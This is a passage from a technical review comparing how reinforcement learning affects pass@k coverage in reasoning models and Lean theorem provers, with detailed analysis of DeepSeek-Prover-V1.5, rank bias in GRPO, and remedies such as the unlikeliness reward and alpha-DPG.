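| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

ProRL lost more than three problems for each one it gained, an imbalance too large for chance to explain, and only 9 of its 48 gains were in mathematics. Chance could easily explain the imbalance in the last row, because a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Some individual gains and losses in every row will also be luck.

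ProRL did better on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles that it had seen in training. The starting model often gave its answers in the wrong format, so Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the scoring more lenient. On one hard graph-colouring task, ProRL then solved 96% of problems on the first try, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Long RL training therefore seems to have produced some expansion, mostly outside mathematics and alongside larger losses.

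*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes a way to reconcile such results, in which training first narrows a model's range and later widens it by encouraging exploration. A run by Wu and colleagues showed the opposite pattern on AIME 2025, where pass@256 rose from 70.0% to 73.3% partway through and ended at 66.7%. On a larger set of olympiad problems, it fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. But the run lasted only 300 steps, so it doesn't rule out a recovery after much longer training.

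### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, and this happens more often when it is allowed many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right answer to a given problem.

Guessing probably helps the starting model more than the RL-trained one, because the starting model's answers vary more. Wu and colleagues found that RL made final answers less varied in every comparison they ran. In 2025, Wen, Liu and colleagues proposed an alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Wu and colleagues report that RL looks better under this measure. The measure's weakness is that a person or another model has to judge the reasoning.

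Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole finding. Yue and colleagues checked the base model's reasoning by hand on problems it rarely solved and found it sound for most of them, though they checked only about 30 problems. The programming results are better evidence, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base models caught up with the trained models there too.

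### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled 256 attempts at each training problem to find problems at or just beyond a model's limit. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the student model trained on the solutions before a stage of GRPO. They repeated this cycle three times with each of five models.

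On average, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the original models, while ordinary RL left it 0.5 points below. The original models had failed 538 problems, counting each model's failures separately, and the trained models solved 226 of them. The trained models still left 350 problems unsolved, so they must have failed 38 that the original models had solved.

The teacher's solutions make this a mixture of RL and distillation, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation raises the whole pass@k curve. Cai and colleagues compare only the original model, ordinary RL and the complete method, so their results can't separate the effect of distillation from that of RL. Some of their baselines also look too low. One starting model, itself distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, less than half of what Yue and colleagues measured for the base Qwen2.5-7B.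 If the test cut off the model's answers or misread their format, some of the apparent expansion may be better formatting. There is also a discrepancy in the number of problems Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left unsolved before training. The published percentages imply 53, but the reported count is 86.

### What carries over to Lean

None of these experiments included a Lean prover. Lean checks the whole proof, so guessed answers can't explain a starting prover catching up when allowed many attempts. If guessing caused much of the crossover in ordinary mathematics, the crossover should be weaker in Lean, though the programming results suggest that it won't disappear.

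The starting models also differ. In the main comparison by Yue and colleagues, the mathematics models began RL as raw base models. A prover such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 begins RL after expert iteration, when it already writes proofs in the right form, so correcting the format improves its results less. ProRL and the coding models are closer comparisons because they also began RL after fine-tuning, and they too lost coverage.

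Lean benchmarks may leave more room for reinforcement learning to expand the set of problems a model can solve. A base model that solves 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts has almost nothing left to gain on that benchmark, whereas many provers still fail on most of PutnamBench. Formal proofs also depend on long runs of correct steps, so making each step slightly more reliable could let a model prove many more theorems.

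The theorems usually chosen for training leave little room for improvement at large budgets. Xin and colleagues kept theorems that their supervised model already proved at a moderate rate. Chen, Zheng and colleagues point out that a problem with a success rate of one in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Training on such theorems can raise a prover's score at large budgets only if what it learns carries over to harder ones. Developers of Lean provers have another source of training theorems, because a model can generate its own and Lean can check the proofs without an answer key.

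## DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5: three training stages compared up to 102,400 attempts

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 dates from August 2024, and later provers have far surpassed it on miniF2F. Its RL version proved 60.2% of the test set with 102,400 attempts per theorem. *Leanabell-Prover* (April 2025) reported 59.8% with 32 attempts.

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 is still useful for studying RL because DeepSeek released its base, supervised and RL versions, and Xin and colleagues tested all three with thousands of attempts per theorem. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) calls it the only widely benchmarked RL-trained Lean prover with a released counterpart that had no RL. Researchers also still use the supervised version as a starting point for RL, though for *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) they first trained it on 500,000 more examples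 because its proofs during RL were poor.

### The training recipe

Xin and colleagues ran GRPO for 800 steps on the roughly 4,500 moderately difficult theorems they had picked from the supervised data, with 32 sampled proofs per theorem and a KL penalty weight of 0.02. The RL stage processed about 1.5 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in the supervised stage. With so little RL, one would expect a modest gain under either hypothesis.

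Each theorem came with two prompts. One asks only for Lean code. The other asks the model to explain its reasoning in comments as it writes the proof, a practice known as *chain of thought*. The RL version's attempts averaged 496 tokens with the comments and 110 without them.

All three versions sampled at temperature 1 and could write up to 2,048 tokens, and Lean had 300 seconds to check each proof. The supervised and RL versions used the prompt that asks for comments. The base model's prompt contained a new set of three human-written proofs for each attempt, picked from miniF2F's validation half. The table gives the percentage of the 244 test theorems that each version proved.

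| Attempts per theorem | Base | Supervised | RL | RL's lead over supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | – | 48.2 | 50.0 | 1.8 |
| 64 | – | 49.6 | 50.7 | 1.1 |
| 128 | 29.7 | 50.4 | 51.6 | 1.2 |
| 3,200 | 39.2 | 53.3 | 54.9 | 1.6 |
| 6,400 | 42.2 | – | – | – |
| 25,600 | – | 55.8 | 58.4 | 2.6 |
| 102,400 | – | 57.4 | 60.2 | 2.8 |

For the supervised and RL versions, the scores up to 3,200 attempts are averages over 16 runs. Those at 25,600 are averages over four runs, and those at 102,400 come from one run each.

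### The supervised stage made most of the difference

With 128 attempts, the supervised version scored 20.7 points above the base model, and RL added only 1.2 more. With 6,400 attempts, the base model still scored six points lower than the supervised version did with 32, so it would need more than 200 times as many attempts to match that score.

The base model improved faster than the supervised version as the number of attempts grew. It was 20.7 points behind at 128 attempts and 14.1 points behind at 3,200. Going from 3,200 to 6,400 attempts raised its score by 3 points, and Xin and colleagues didn't test it beyond that. If it kept gaining 2 to 3 points per doubling, it would need roughly 25,000 to 50,000 attempts to match the score the supervised version reached with 32.

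DeepSeek's web page for the model lists scores of 42.2%, 57.4% and 60.2% for the base, supervised and reinforcement learning versions. The base score comes from 6,400 attempts and the other two from 102,400, so the gap between the base and supervised versions looks larger than it would if all three had the same number of attempts.

Some of the supervised stage's gain probably came from learning the expected form of a Lean proof. The base model was given only three examples, while the supervised version had trained on millions of sequences, including proofs of miniF2F's validation problems. The base model can clearly write some valid proofs, though, so if it proved nothing in another test, the prompt or the checking would be the first thing to suspect.

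The supervised stage included expert iteration, which already relied on Lean to check the model's proofs, so imitation of existing proofs doesn't explain the whole gain either. Xin and colleagues drew the final training set from challenging problems that the model had solved by tree search, and they say this process mirrors the trial-and-error loop of RL.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes the model for ordinary mathematics that V1.5 was built from, treats fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers as a simplified form of RL. In its experiments, this method worked better when the answers came from the current version of the model, and GRPO did better still.

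If expert iteration had already enabled V1.5 to prove new theorems, those theorems would count towards the supervised version's score. Comparing the RL version with the base version, as *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* does, combines the effects of supervised training and RL, and most of the difference comes from supervised training.

### The claim about fundamental capabilities

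*DeepSeekMath* also reported sharpening, more than a year before Yue and colleagues' study. On two sets of ordinary mathematics problems, RL made the most common of K sampled answers correct more often but didn't raise pass@K. The paper attributes the improvement to an increase in how often the model gives correct answers it could already produce, "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities".

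Several members of that team also worked on V1.5. In the August 2024 version of their paper, Xin and colleagues contrasted Lean with this earlier result when they claimed a "genuine enhancement of fundamental capabilities". The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 omits the phrase but still claims that RL generally enhances the model's capabilities.

The RL stages of DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 both used GRPO and took their training problems from the data for the preceding supervised stage. DeepSeekMath suggests that this reuse of problems, together with plain sampling, may be why its RL stage failed to raise pass@K. Yet the RL version of V1.5 scored higher on miniF2F at every budget tested, despite the same reuse.

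On miniF2F, the starting model does not catch up with the RL model within 102,400 attempts, whereas the starting models in Yue and colleagues' experiments usually caught up within a few hundred. The RL model's lead in the table shrinks from 1.8 percentage points at 32 attempts to 1.1 at 64, then grows to 2.8.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which describes a model for ordinary mathematics and programming, reports that the gain from RL on AIME 2025 fell from 8.3 points with 8 attempts to 1.2 with 128. It attributes this to AIME's limited range of possible answers. Guessing an answer can't help a Lean prover, which may partly explain why V1.5's lead didn't shrink in the same way. But the paper also reports a 5-point gain on a programming benchmark with 128 attempts, so RL's lead can last to that many attempts outside Lean too.

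### How many attempts RL saves

A lead in percentage points can grow without any new abilities, which is easier to see from the attempt ratio. Xin and colleagues tested only a few budgets, so estimating the ratio requires an assumption about the scores between them. A simple assumption is that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

For example, the RL version scored 51.6% with 128 attempts. The supervised version scored 50.4% with 128 and 53.3% with 3,200, so it had to gain 1.2 of those 2.9 points to draw level. The estimated number of attempts is

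$$128 \times \left(\frac{3200}{128}\right)^{1.2/2.9} \approx 485,$$

which is 3.8 times as many as the RL version used. The same calculation at other budgets gives:

| RL attempts | RL score (%) | Supervised attempts for the same score | Attempt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50.0 | about 90 | 2.8 |
| 128 | 51.6 | about 485 | 3.8 |
| 3,200 | 54.9 | about 12,100 | 3.8 |
| 25,600 | 58.4 | more than 102,400 | more than 4 |

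These ratios are rough because the curves are nearly flat. Around 3,200 attempts, an error of half a point in one score would change the ratio by a factor of about 1.5.

The attempt ratio stayed near 4 or rose as the number of attempts grew, which suggests that RL also helped with theorems that the supervised version rarely proved. If RL had helped only with easy theorems, the ratio would have fallen towards 1. The result is still compatible with sharpening. If RL quadrupled the success rate on every hard theorem, a proof that the supervised version found once in 10,000 attempts would turn up once in 2,500, and the ratio would stay at about 4 for large numbers of attempts.

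Slightly more reliable steps would be enough to produce such an effect. If each step of a ten-step proof becomes 15% more likely to be right, the whole proof becomes about four times as likely to be right. Xin and colleagues give a similar reason for using RL. They argue that training the model on its own attempts makes it less likely to get the proof state wrong partway through.

When Xin and colleagues split its attempts equally between the two prompts, the supervised version also reached the RL version's score of 58.4%. It scored 58.2% with 102,400 attempts and 58.6% with 204,800, so it needed at most eight times as many attempts as the RL version, though it may not have proved the same theorems.

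### Seven theorems

At 102,400 attempts, the supervised version proved 140 theorems and the RL version proved 147. The 2.8-point difference is seven theorems, and it comes from a single run of each model.

The scores at 25,600 attempts are more reliable. Judging by the variation among the four runs, the RL version's 2.6-point lead has a standard error of about half a point, so lucky sampling probably doesn't explain its lead on these particular theorems. The single runs at 102,400 attempts may not be separate evidence, since four runs of 25,600 add up to the same total.

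It is less certain that the lead would carry over to similar theorems. That depends partly on how many theorems the model lost. A *sign test* compares the number of theorems gained with the number lost.

If the RL version gained seven theorems and lost none, the probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, by chance alone would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016. This would be fairly good evidence of a real improvement. If it gained twelve and lost five, the net gain would still be seven, but the probability would be about 0.14, which chance could easily explain. With nine gains and two losses, the probability would be about 0.065, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

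The paper doesn't list which theorems each version proved, so nobody can run this test from the published results, but it does give counts by category. The RL version proved two more problems from the AMC, an American school competition, and two more number-theory problems from the MATH collection. Among the problems written specially for miniF2F, it proved two more in number theory and one more in algebra. Both versions proved the same number in each of the other four categories, including 2 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 6 of 15 from AIME.

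No category has a lower count after RL, as one would expect if the model had lost few theorems or none. But the model could have lost some theorems in a category and gained at least as many others. For example, both versions proved 56 of the 70 algebra problems from MATH, but not necessarily the same 56.

However many other theorems it lost, the RL version must have proved at least seven that the supervised version failed to prove in 102,400 attempts. RL may have made these theorems newly provable, but the supervised version could also have missed them by chance. If it had a one in 100,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it would still fail all 102,400 attempts about 36% of the time. Retesting it on only the disputed theorems would have taken a small fraction of the original experiment's compute.

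### Tree search and the choice of prompt

Xin and colleagues also tested both versions with their tree search, RMaxTS, which favours attempts that lead to new proof states. Each continuation of a partial proof counts as one attempt. With 102,400 attempts, the supervised version proved 144 theorems (59.0%) and the RL version proved 153 (62.7%). These are again single runs.

The lead of nine theorems shows that RL still helped with a better search, but the search also raised the supervised version's score. With tree search, both prompts and 204,800 attempts, the supervised version proved 147 theorems, as many as the RL version proved with 102,400 whole-proof attempts. If the two sets were largely the same, the supervised version could already prove most of the seven theorems that RL appeared to add. In that same tree-search setup, the RL version proved 155 theorems, eight more than the supervised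 version.

The growth of the lead depends on the prompt:

| Method and prompt | RL's lead at 25,600 attempts | RL's lead at 102,400 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, with comments | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Whole proofs, code only | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Tree search, with comments | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Tree search, code only | 2.7 | 1.6 |

As the number of attempts quadrupled, the RL version's lead grew slightly with comments and shrank without them. All these changes are small enough to be noise in single runs, so the growth to 2.8 points in the main results is weak evidence that RL matters more with more attempts. More impressively, the RL version led in all 14 comparisons that Xin and colleagues made between the two versions on miniF2F at 25,600 attempts or more. But these comparisons use the same two models and the same 244 theorems, so they are far from 14 independent confirmations.

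### ProofNet

The results on a second benchmark look more like sharpening. ProofNet has 371 problems from undergraduate textbooks, on subjects such as analysis, abstract algebra and topology. Xin and colleagues used the validation half in expert iteration, so the 186 problems in the test half make a fairer test. The scores are percentages of that half:

| Attempts per theorem | Base | Supervised | RL |
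|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 18.2 |
| 3,200 | 15.6 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| 25,600 | – | 23.7 | 23.7 |

The RL version's lead fell from 2.3 points to 1.0 and then to zero, with both versions proving 44 theorems. On the two halves together, the supervised version finished ahead, 85 to 84. With tree search and 25,600 attempts, the supervised version led 48 to 47 on the test half, but the RL version led 94 to 92 overall. The scores at 25,600 attempts are from single runs, and differences of one or two theorems don't establish a crossover, but they show that the RL version's persistent lead on miniF2F didn't extend to this benchmark.

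The base model's ProofNet scores also need careful interpretation, because the model had some help. The example proofs in its prompts came from the RL version, which had already been through both later stages of training.

Xin and colleagues' method of choosing their final models may have raised the models' scores on miniF2F. They ran each of the two later training stages three times with different random seeds, and tested the model on miniF2F's test half every 100 steps. They picked a version near the peak of each run, compared the three, and retested the best one with fresh samples. They describe the final scores as unbiased. Retesting removes the effect of lucky attempts during selection, but not the advantage of choosing a model that happens to suit these particular theorems.

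This advantage was probably small at 128 attempts. The three RL runs scored between 51.2% and 51.4%, and the three supervised runs between 49.9% and 50.6%, so even the weakest RL run beat the best supervised one. But all three RL runs started from the same supervised model, and Xin and colleagues reported results for larger numbers of attempts only for the chosen versions.

Selection on miniF2F could therefore explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks, but so could subject matter, since miniF2F concentrates on school algebra and number theory. Testing the same two versions on other theorems would help separate these explanations. He et al. later did this with theorems from Lean Workbook, though V1.5's supervised stage had already used data from that collection.

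## A GRPO run that lost ground at large budgets, and its repair

In June 2025, two months after Yue and colleagues' study of ordinary mathematics, Andre He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported a crossover in Lean. They trained the supervised version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with GRPO, and the resulting model proved more theorems than the original at small budgets but fewer at large ones. They attributed the loss at large budgets to the way GRPO treats rare proofs, and found changes to the training that turned it into a gain.

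### A small run on theorems known to be provable

DeepSeek had not released its training theorems, so He et al. took about 10,000 statements from Lean Workbook. They chose statements that another prover had already proved in a very large search, because GRPO can't learn from a theorem that can't be proved. They added the 244 validation problems from miniF2F, held back 200 theorems for testing, and trained on the remaining 9,600 or so. The test theorems therefore closely resemble the training theorems. He et al. didn't rely on miniF2F's test half for most comparisons because its results were too erratic for training runs of this size.

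The run used most of DeepSeek's settings, including 32 attempts per theorem and a KL penalty weight of 0.02. DeepSeek's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, made training unstable, so the run used a fifth of that rate. The model went through the training theorems once. It could write at most 512 tokens per proof, which was enough for over 99.5% of its attempts. The training program skipped theorems whose attempts all succeeded or all failed, and updated the model only after collecting a full batch from the other theorems.

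For the test, each model wrote 512 proofs of each held-out theorem. The researchers split these into blocks, which gave 32 estimates of pass@16, four of pass@128 and one of pass@512. GRPO raised the score substantially up to 16 attempts, but the gain then shrank, and at the largest budgets the trained model scored below the original. The scores at those budgets are also the noisiest, because each comes from only one or two blocks, and a single theorem changes a block's score by half a percentage point.

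### Why rare successes decide the score

A model that proves a theorem with probability p per attempt has a chance of about 1 − e^(−kp) of proving it within k attempts, if p is small. Suppose training raises p by a small fraction δ, to (1 + δ)p. The curve's slope at p is about k·e^(−kp), and p has moved by δp, so the chance of a proof rises by about

$$\delta \cdot kp \cdot e^{-kp}.$$

This is largest when kp = 1, or p = 1/k. If p is much larger, the model was going to prove the theorem anyway. If p is much smaller, the model will probably still fail. The table shows how many percentage points a theorem's pass@k gains when p rises by 20%:

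| Starting p | Gain at 1 attempt | Gain at 16 attempts | Gain at 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1/16 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| 1/512 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 6.7 |

In the bottom right cell, the chance of a proof rises from 63% to 70%. To improve pass@512, training therefore has to raise the success rate on theorems that the model proves about once in 512 attempts.

He and colleagues chose 20% as an illustration because GRPO's cap stops rewarding a correct proof once an update has raised its probability by a set fraction. They make the simplifying assumption that every correct proof reaches the cap. A full training run includes many such updates.

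The argument explains why GRPO might gain nothing at 512 attempts, but not why it would lose ground, since raising p can only help. To fall behind, the trained model must have become less likely to prove some theorems that the supervised version proved only rarely. Such losses matter most when p is near 1/512, where a 20% fall in p cuts the chance of a proof within 512 attempts from 63% to 55%.

### Rank bias

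To see whether GRPO was neglecting rare proofs, the researchers examined the training samples for the first 800 theorems. They ranked the 32 attempts in each group from most to least likely under the supervised version, then checked whether GRPO training had raised the probability of each correct proof. A rank's *uplift rate* is the share of correct proofs at that rank whose probability rose. They used this yes-or-no measure instead of probability ratios because the ratios varied widely and included extreme outliers.

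GRPO was more likely to raise the probability of a correct proof if the proof was already common, and it almost never did so for the rarest ones. He et al. call this *rank bias*. GRPO's formula doesn't favor common proofs, because every correct proof in a group gets the same advantage, and a rare proof needs less added probability to reach the cap. They suspect the bias comes from the optimizer, the procedure that turns the formula into changes to the model's parameters.

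One plausible mechanism is that common proofs resemble each other. Suppose a group has twenty successful proofs, of which eighteen open with the same tactic and two take another route. The eighteen all push the parameters in much the same direction. Because probabilities sum to one, the common route can then become more likely and the rare one less likely, even though Lean accepted both.

Rank bias also appeared in a toy environment with no language model. A small neural network sees a list s of ten numbers and picks one of 128 actions. Each action a has its own hidden list v of ten numbers, and the network gets a reward of 1 if

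$$s \cdot v_a \ge \tau,$$

where s·v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the threshold τ sets the difficulty. After 200 steps of GRPO with τ = 1, the network's score had improved at every budget from 1 to 32 attempts. When the researchers tested it at τ = 4 and τ = 5, where fewer actions earn the reward, pass@32 had got worse during training. Uplift rates showed the same bias towards actions that were already likely. The toy result makes it less likely that the Lean finding comes from some peculiarity of DeepSeek's prover.

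However, the uplift rates don't fully link rank bias to the loss at large budgets. A proof's rank in its group doesn't measure how often the model proves the theorem. If a model proves a theorem in half its attempts, making a rarer proof more likely adds nothing to pass@512 on that theorem. The theorems that matter at large budgets usually have one success in a group of 32 or none, and a lone success can have any rank. Rank bias therefore matters at large budgets mainly if variety on easier theorems carries over to harder ones, which is plausible but which the uplift rates don't test.

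Some of the bias could also be a preference for short proofs. A proof's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long proofs tend to rank low.

### A bonus for unlikely proofs

The first repair, the *unlikeliness reward*, pays less for correct proofs that the model already finds likely. The program ranks the G attempts in a group by their probability under the current model, with rank 0 for the likeliest. A wrong proof still gets nothing. A correct one gets

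$$r = 1 - \beta\,\frac{G - \text{rank}}{G},$$

with β = 0.25. The likeliest attempt, if correct, earns 0.75, and the least likely earns almost 1.

For example, take a group of four in which only the third likeliest attempt fails. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages as before:

| Attempt | Accepted by Lean | Plain reward | Plain advantage | Unlikeliness reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
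| Likeliest | yes | 1 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Second | yes | 1 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Third | no | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.70 |
| Least likely | yes | 1 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The rarest proof now gets two and a half times the weight of the commonest one.

The reward has a stronger effect on easy theorems. If 31 of 32 attempts succeed and the least likely attempt fails, the mean reward is 0.84. The twelve most likely proofs receive less than that, so their advantages are negative and training makes these correct proofs less likely. This may be why the reward slightly lowers pass@1 and pass@2. Groups in which all 32 attempts succeed would have the same problem, but the program still discards them before it adjusts the rewards.

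If only one attempt in a group succeeds, the reward does not change that attempt's advantage. The success may receive 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 1, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference, so the advantage is about 5.6 either way. The method therefore gives no extra weight to the hardest theorems that produce any signal. It only shifts weight among different proofs of the same theorem, so any improvement in scores at large budgets must come from keeping the model's proofs varied.

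### More updates from each batch

He and colleagues also found that updating the model more than once on the same batch of proofs helps. Most implementations of GRPO make only one pass over a batch. Suppose a proof stops affecting the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and the first pass raises a common proof's probability by 20% but a rare proof's by only 5%. On the second pass, the common proof has no further effect, so the rare proof has more influence on the update.

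Extra passes strengthened the overall training signal enough for rare proofs to benefit too, but they didn't remove rank bias. A second pass also lengthened each step by over a third, since sampling and checking a batch of 16 theorems took about 120 seconds and each pass took about 70. With four passes, training became unstable. The researchers therefore prefer the unlikeliness reward, although their best result came from combining it with a second pass.

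### Separating the repairs from the KL penalty

All the repaired runs also had a KL penalty of 0.10, five times the weight in the plain run, which could by itself account for the improvement. To test this, a control run used the stronger penalty with no other change. Its score at large budgets no longer fell below the supervised version's, but it didn't rise much above it, and training still didn't make the rarest proofs more likely. On the held-out theorems, the KL penalty was therefore enough to prevent the loss, but the gain over the supervised version came from the repairs. The error bars cover only repeated sampling from the trained models, not variation between training runs.

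The researchers also counted how many of the 9,600 training theorems each model proved during its run, with 32 attempts per theorem. Each theorem appeared only once per run, so the model had not yet trained on it when trying to prove it.

| Training | KL weight | Passes per batch | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised version) | – | – | 7,707 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.02 | 1 | 7,860 |
| Extra pass | 0.10 | 2 | 8,008 |
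| Two extra passes | 0.10 | 3 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 0.10 | 1 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and extra pass | 0.10 | 2 | 8,065 |

Judging by the spread of scores on the held-out set, chance in sampling would typically shift the difference between two of these counts by about 18 theorems. Plain GRPO's gain of 153 and the best repair's lead of 205 over plain GRPO are both far larger. The differences among the repaired runs are less certain. These counts don't include the control run with only the stronger KL penalty, so the penalty could explain part of the repaired runs' gain over plain GRPO.

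The number of different proofs the model wrote per step fell steadily in most runs. With the unlikeliness reward and an extra pass, it fell at first and then recovered, as expected if the method works by preserving variety.

### DeepSeek's own GRPO model on the same theorems

For a final comparison, He and colleagues trained a model with the unlikeliness reward and an extra pass on a different set of 11,000 harder theorems from Lean Workbook, all of which Lin and colleagues had already proved with Goedel-Prover. They left out the 200 held-out theorems. They then tested their model against DeepSeek's supervised and RL versions. The scores are percentages:

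| Test set | Attempts | Supervised | DeepSeek's RL version | Repaired GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out theorems | 32 | 78.3 | 84.8 | 84.3 |
| Held-out theorems | 128 | 83.1 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| miniF2F test | 32 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 48.8 |
| miniF2F test | 128 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 50.6 |

The repaired model and DeepSeek's perform about equally well, and at 128 attempts each is slightly ahead on the test that favors it. The repaired model leads on the held-out set, which comes from the same collection as its training theorems, and DeepSeek's leads on miniF2F, which DeepSeek used to choose its final model.

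DeepSeek's scores also complicate the diagnosis of GRPO. Its RL version was trained with ordinary GRPO, with a weak KL penalty and no unlikeliness reward, yet it beat its starting point on the held-out theorems by 4.4 points at 128 attempts, or about nine theorems. It proved more theorems with 32 attempts than the supervised version did with 128, so its attempt ratio at 32 was above 4. GRPO therefore does not always reduce the number of theorems a model proves at large budgets. The lead did narrow from 6.5 points at 32 attempts to 4.4 at 128, and the supervised version could still overtake the RL version on these theorems beyond 128 attempts. On miniF2F, Xin and colleagues found no such crossover up to 102,400 attempts.

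DeepSeek may have trained on some of the held-out theorems, since it also used Lean Workbook. Outsiders can't check this without its training list. Overlap with the supervised stage's data would help both of DeepSeek's versions, while overlap with the RL stage's data would help only the RL version. The latter probably wouldn't help much at 128 attempts, because the RL version's lead there must come mostly from theorems that the supervised version rarely proved, and DeepSeek would have left those out of its RL stage.

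The difference between the two plain GRPO runs more likely comes from the recipes. DeepSeek used about half as many theorems as He and colleagues and avoided the hardest, whereas the supervised version failed to prove a fifth of theirs within 32 attempts. DeepSeek also used a higher learning rate, kept the best of three runs, and trained for much longer. The run by He and colleagues used 9,600 groups of 32 proofs of up to 512 tokens each. That is at most 157 million tokens, about a tenth of what DeepSeek's RL stage processed.

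No experiment has varied these one at a time. Longer training would be a surprising explanation, because in Yue and colleagues' experiments coverage fell further as training went on.

### A second team finds the crossover

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, repeated the experiment at NAVER Labs Europe with their own code. They used the same supervised prover, about 10,000 provable theorems from Lean Workbook with 200 held back, and up to 256 attempts. Their plain GRPO model also started well ahead, but the supervised model overtook it at around 16 attempts, so the first crossover is unlikely to have been a fluke of one noisy block. The repeat wasn't exact, because their GRPO had no KL penalty and didn't divide by the standard deviation. It also gives little evidence about other provers, because both experiments started from the same model.

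They then sorted the held-out theorems by how often each model proved them. After plain GRPO, many theorems that the supervised model had proved only some of the time became easy, but others that the supervised model had proved went unproved in 256 attempts. With a strong KL penalty, fewer theorems became easy and only three went from proved to unproved, which could be bad luck.

The two teams' results on the unlikeliness reward agree only in part. Kruszewski and colleagues found that it raised pass@1 but changed pass@256 little. This confirms that the reward can prevent the loss at large budgets, but not that it produces the substantial gain seen in the original experiment. Most of their runs had no KL penalty, which could explain the difference if this run had none either.

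Their own method begins with a description of the ideal result. Training should remove the starting model's wrong proofs and keep the correct ones in their original proportions. If the starting model proves a theorem with probability Z and writes a particular correct proof y with probability q(y), the target probability for that proof is

$$p(y) = \frac{q(y)}{Z}.$$

As the KL penalty approaches zero, the theoretical optimum of RL approaches the same target. In practice, a model can't match the target perfectly, and the result depends on which errors the training punishes. Ordinary RL implicitly minimizes a measure called the *reverse KL divergence*, which heavily punishes wrong proofs but barely punishes the omission of correct ones. The *forward KL divergence* punishes omissions, but tolerates more wrong proofs. The new method, α-DPG, has a setting α between 0 and 1 that moves from forward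 to reverse. If the current model gives a proof probability π(y), the proof's reward is

$$\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,$$

with a cap of 10. A wrong proof has p(y) = 0 and always gets −1.

Suppose two correct proofs both have a target probability of 0.01, and the current model writes one with probability 0.02 and the other with probability 0.001. With α = 0.25, the overrepresented proof gets a reward of −0.41 and the underrepresented one gets 4.6. With α = 0.999, both get almost 0, so only correctness matters, as in ordinary RL.

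The model trained with α = 0.25 had the highest pass@256 in the study. It beat the supervised model at every number of attempts measured, and the model trained with the unlikeliness reward at four or more. With α = 0.999, the results resembled plain GRPO's, including the loss of previously solved theorems. Changing α alone moved the model between high first-try success and broad coverage.

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that RL reweights what the starting model can already do and doesn't create fundamentally new capabilities. Their direct evidence for this is thin. They ran a perplexity test on a single theorem, using 16 proofs from each model, and the GRPO model's 16 proofs were all the same. They have better evidence that the loss of coverage depends on the training objective, because the starting model, theorems and checker stayed the same when the objective changed.

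### Rewarding success within k attempts

One can also make pass@k itself the goal of training. Ordinary RL aims to raise p on every theorem by as much as possible. If the goal is 1 − (1 − p)^k, a small increase in p is worth

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

times as much as it is in ordinary RL. With k = 16, this factor is about 14 for a theorem that the model proves in 1% of attempts and about 0.0005 for one that it proves in half. Training then nearly ignores theorems that the model will prove within 16 attempts anyway, and it puts most weight on hard theorems, which the unlikeliness reward doesn't do.

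A method of this kind in Kruszewski and colleagues' comparison improved coverage and left pass@1 almost unchanged, the opposite of plain GRPO's result. It still learns nothing from a theorem when every sampled attempt fails.

The same idea works for supervised training, where the model imitates known proofs. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that ordinary imitation can make a model overconfident, mainly because of the easy examples, and that this lowers its success rate when it gets many attempts. The paper's remedy reduces the weight of any example that the model would already reproduce within N attempts. Supervised training, like RL, can therefore raise first-try success while lowering success at large budgets.

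Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, extended this approach to tree search in Lean. For N whole attempts, if the model writes the example proof with probability π, the example's weight compared with ordinary imitation is

$$\frac{N\pi(1-\pi)^{N-1}}{1-(1-\pi)^N}.$$

With N = 256, a proof with probability 0.001 keeps 88% of its usual weight, while one with probability 0.05 keeps almost none. Tree search needs approximations because an example proof doesn't show what happens when the search leaves that proof's path. The new losses beat ordinary imitation with all six search methods tested, and the gains were larger with a budget of 256 sampled tactics than with 16.

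### A loss at 32 attempts, and slow proofs

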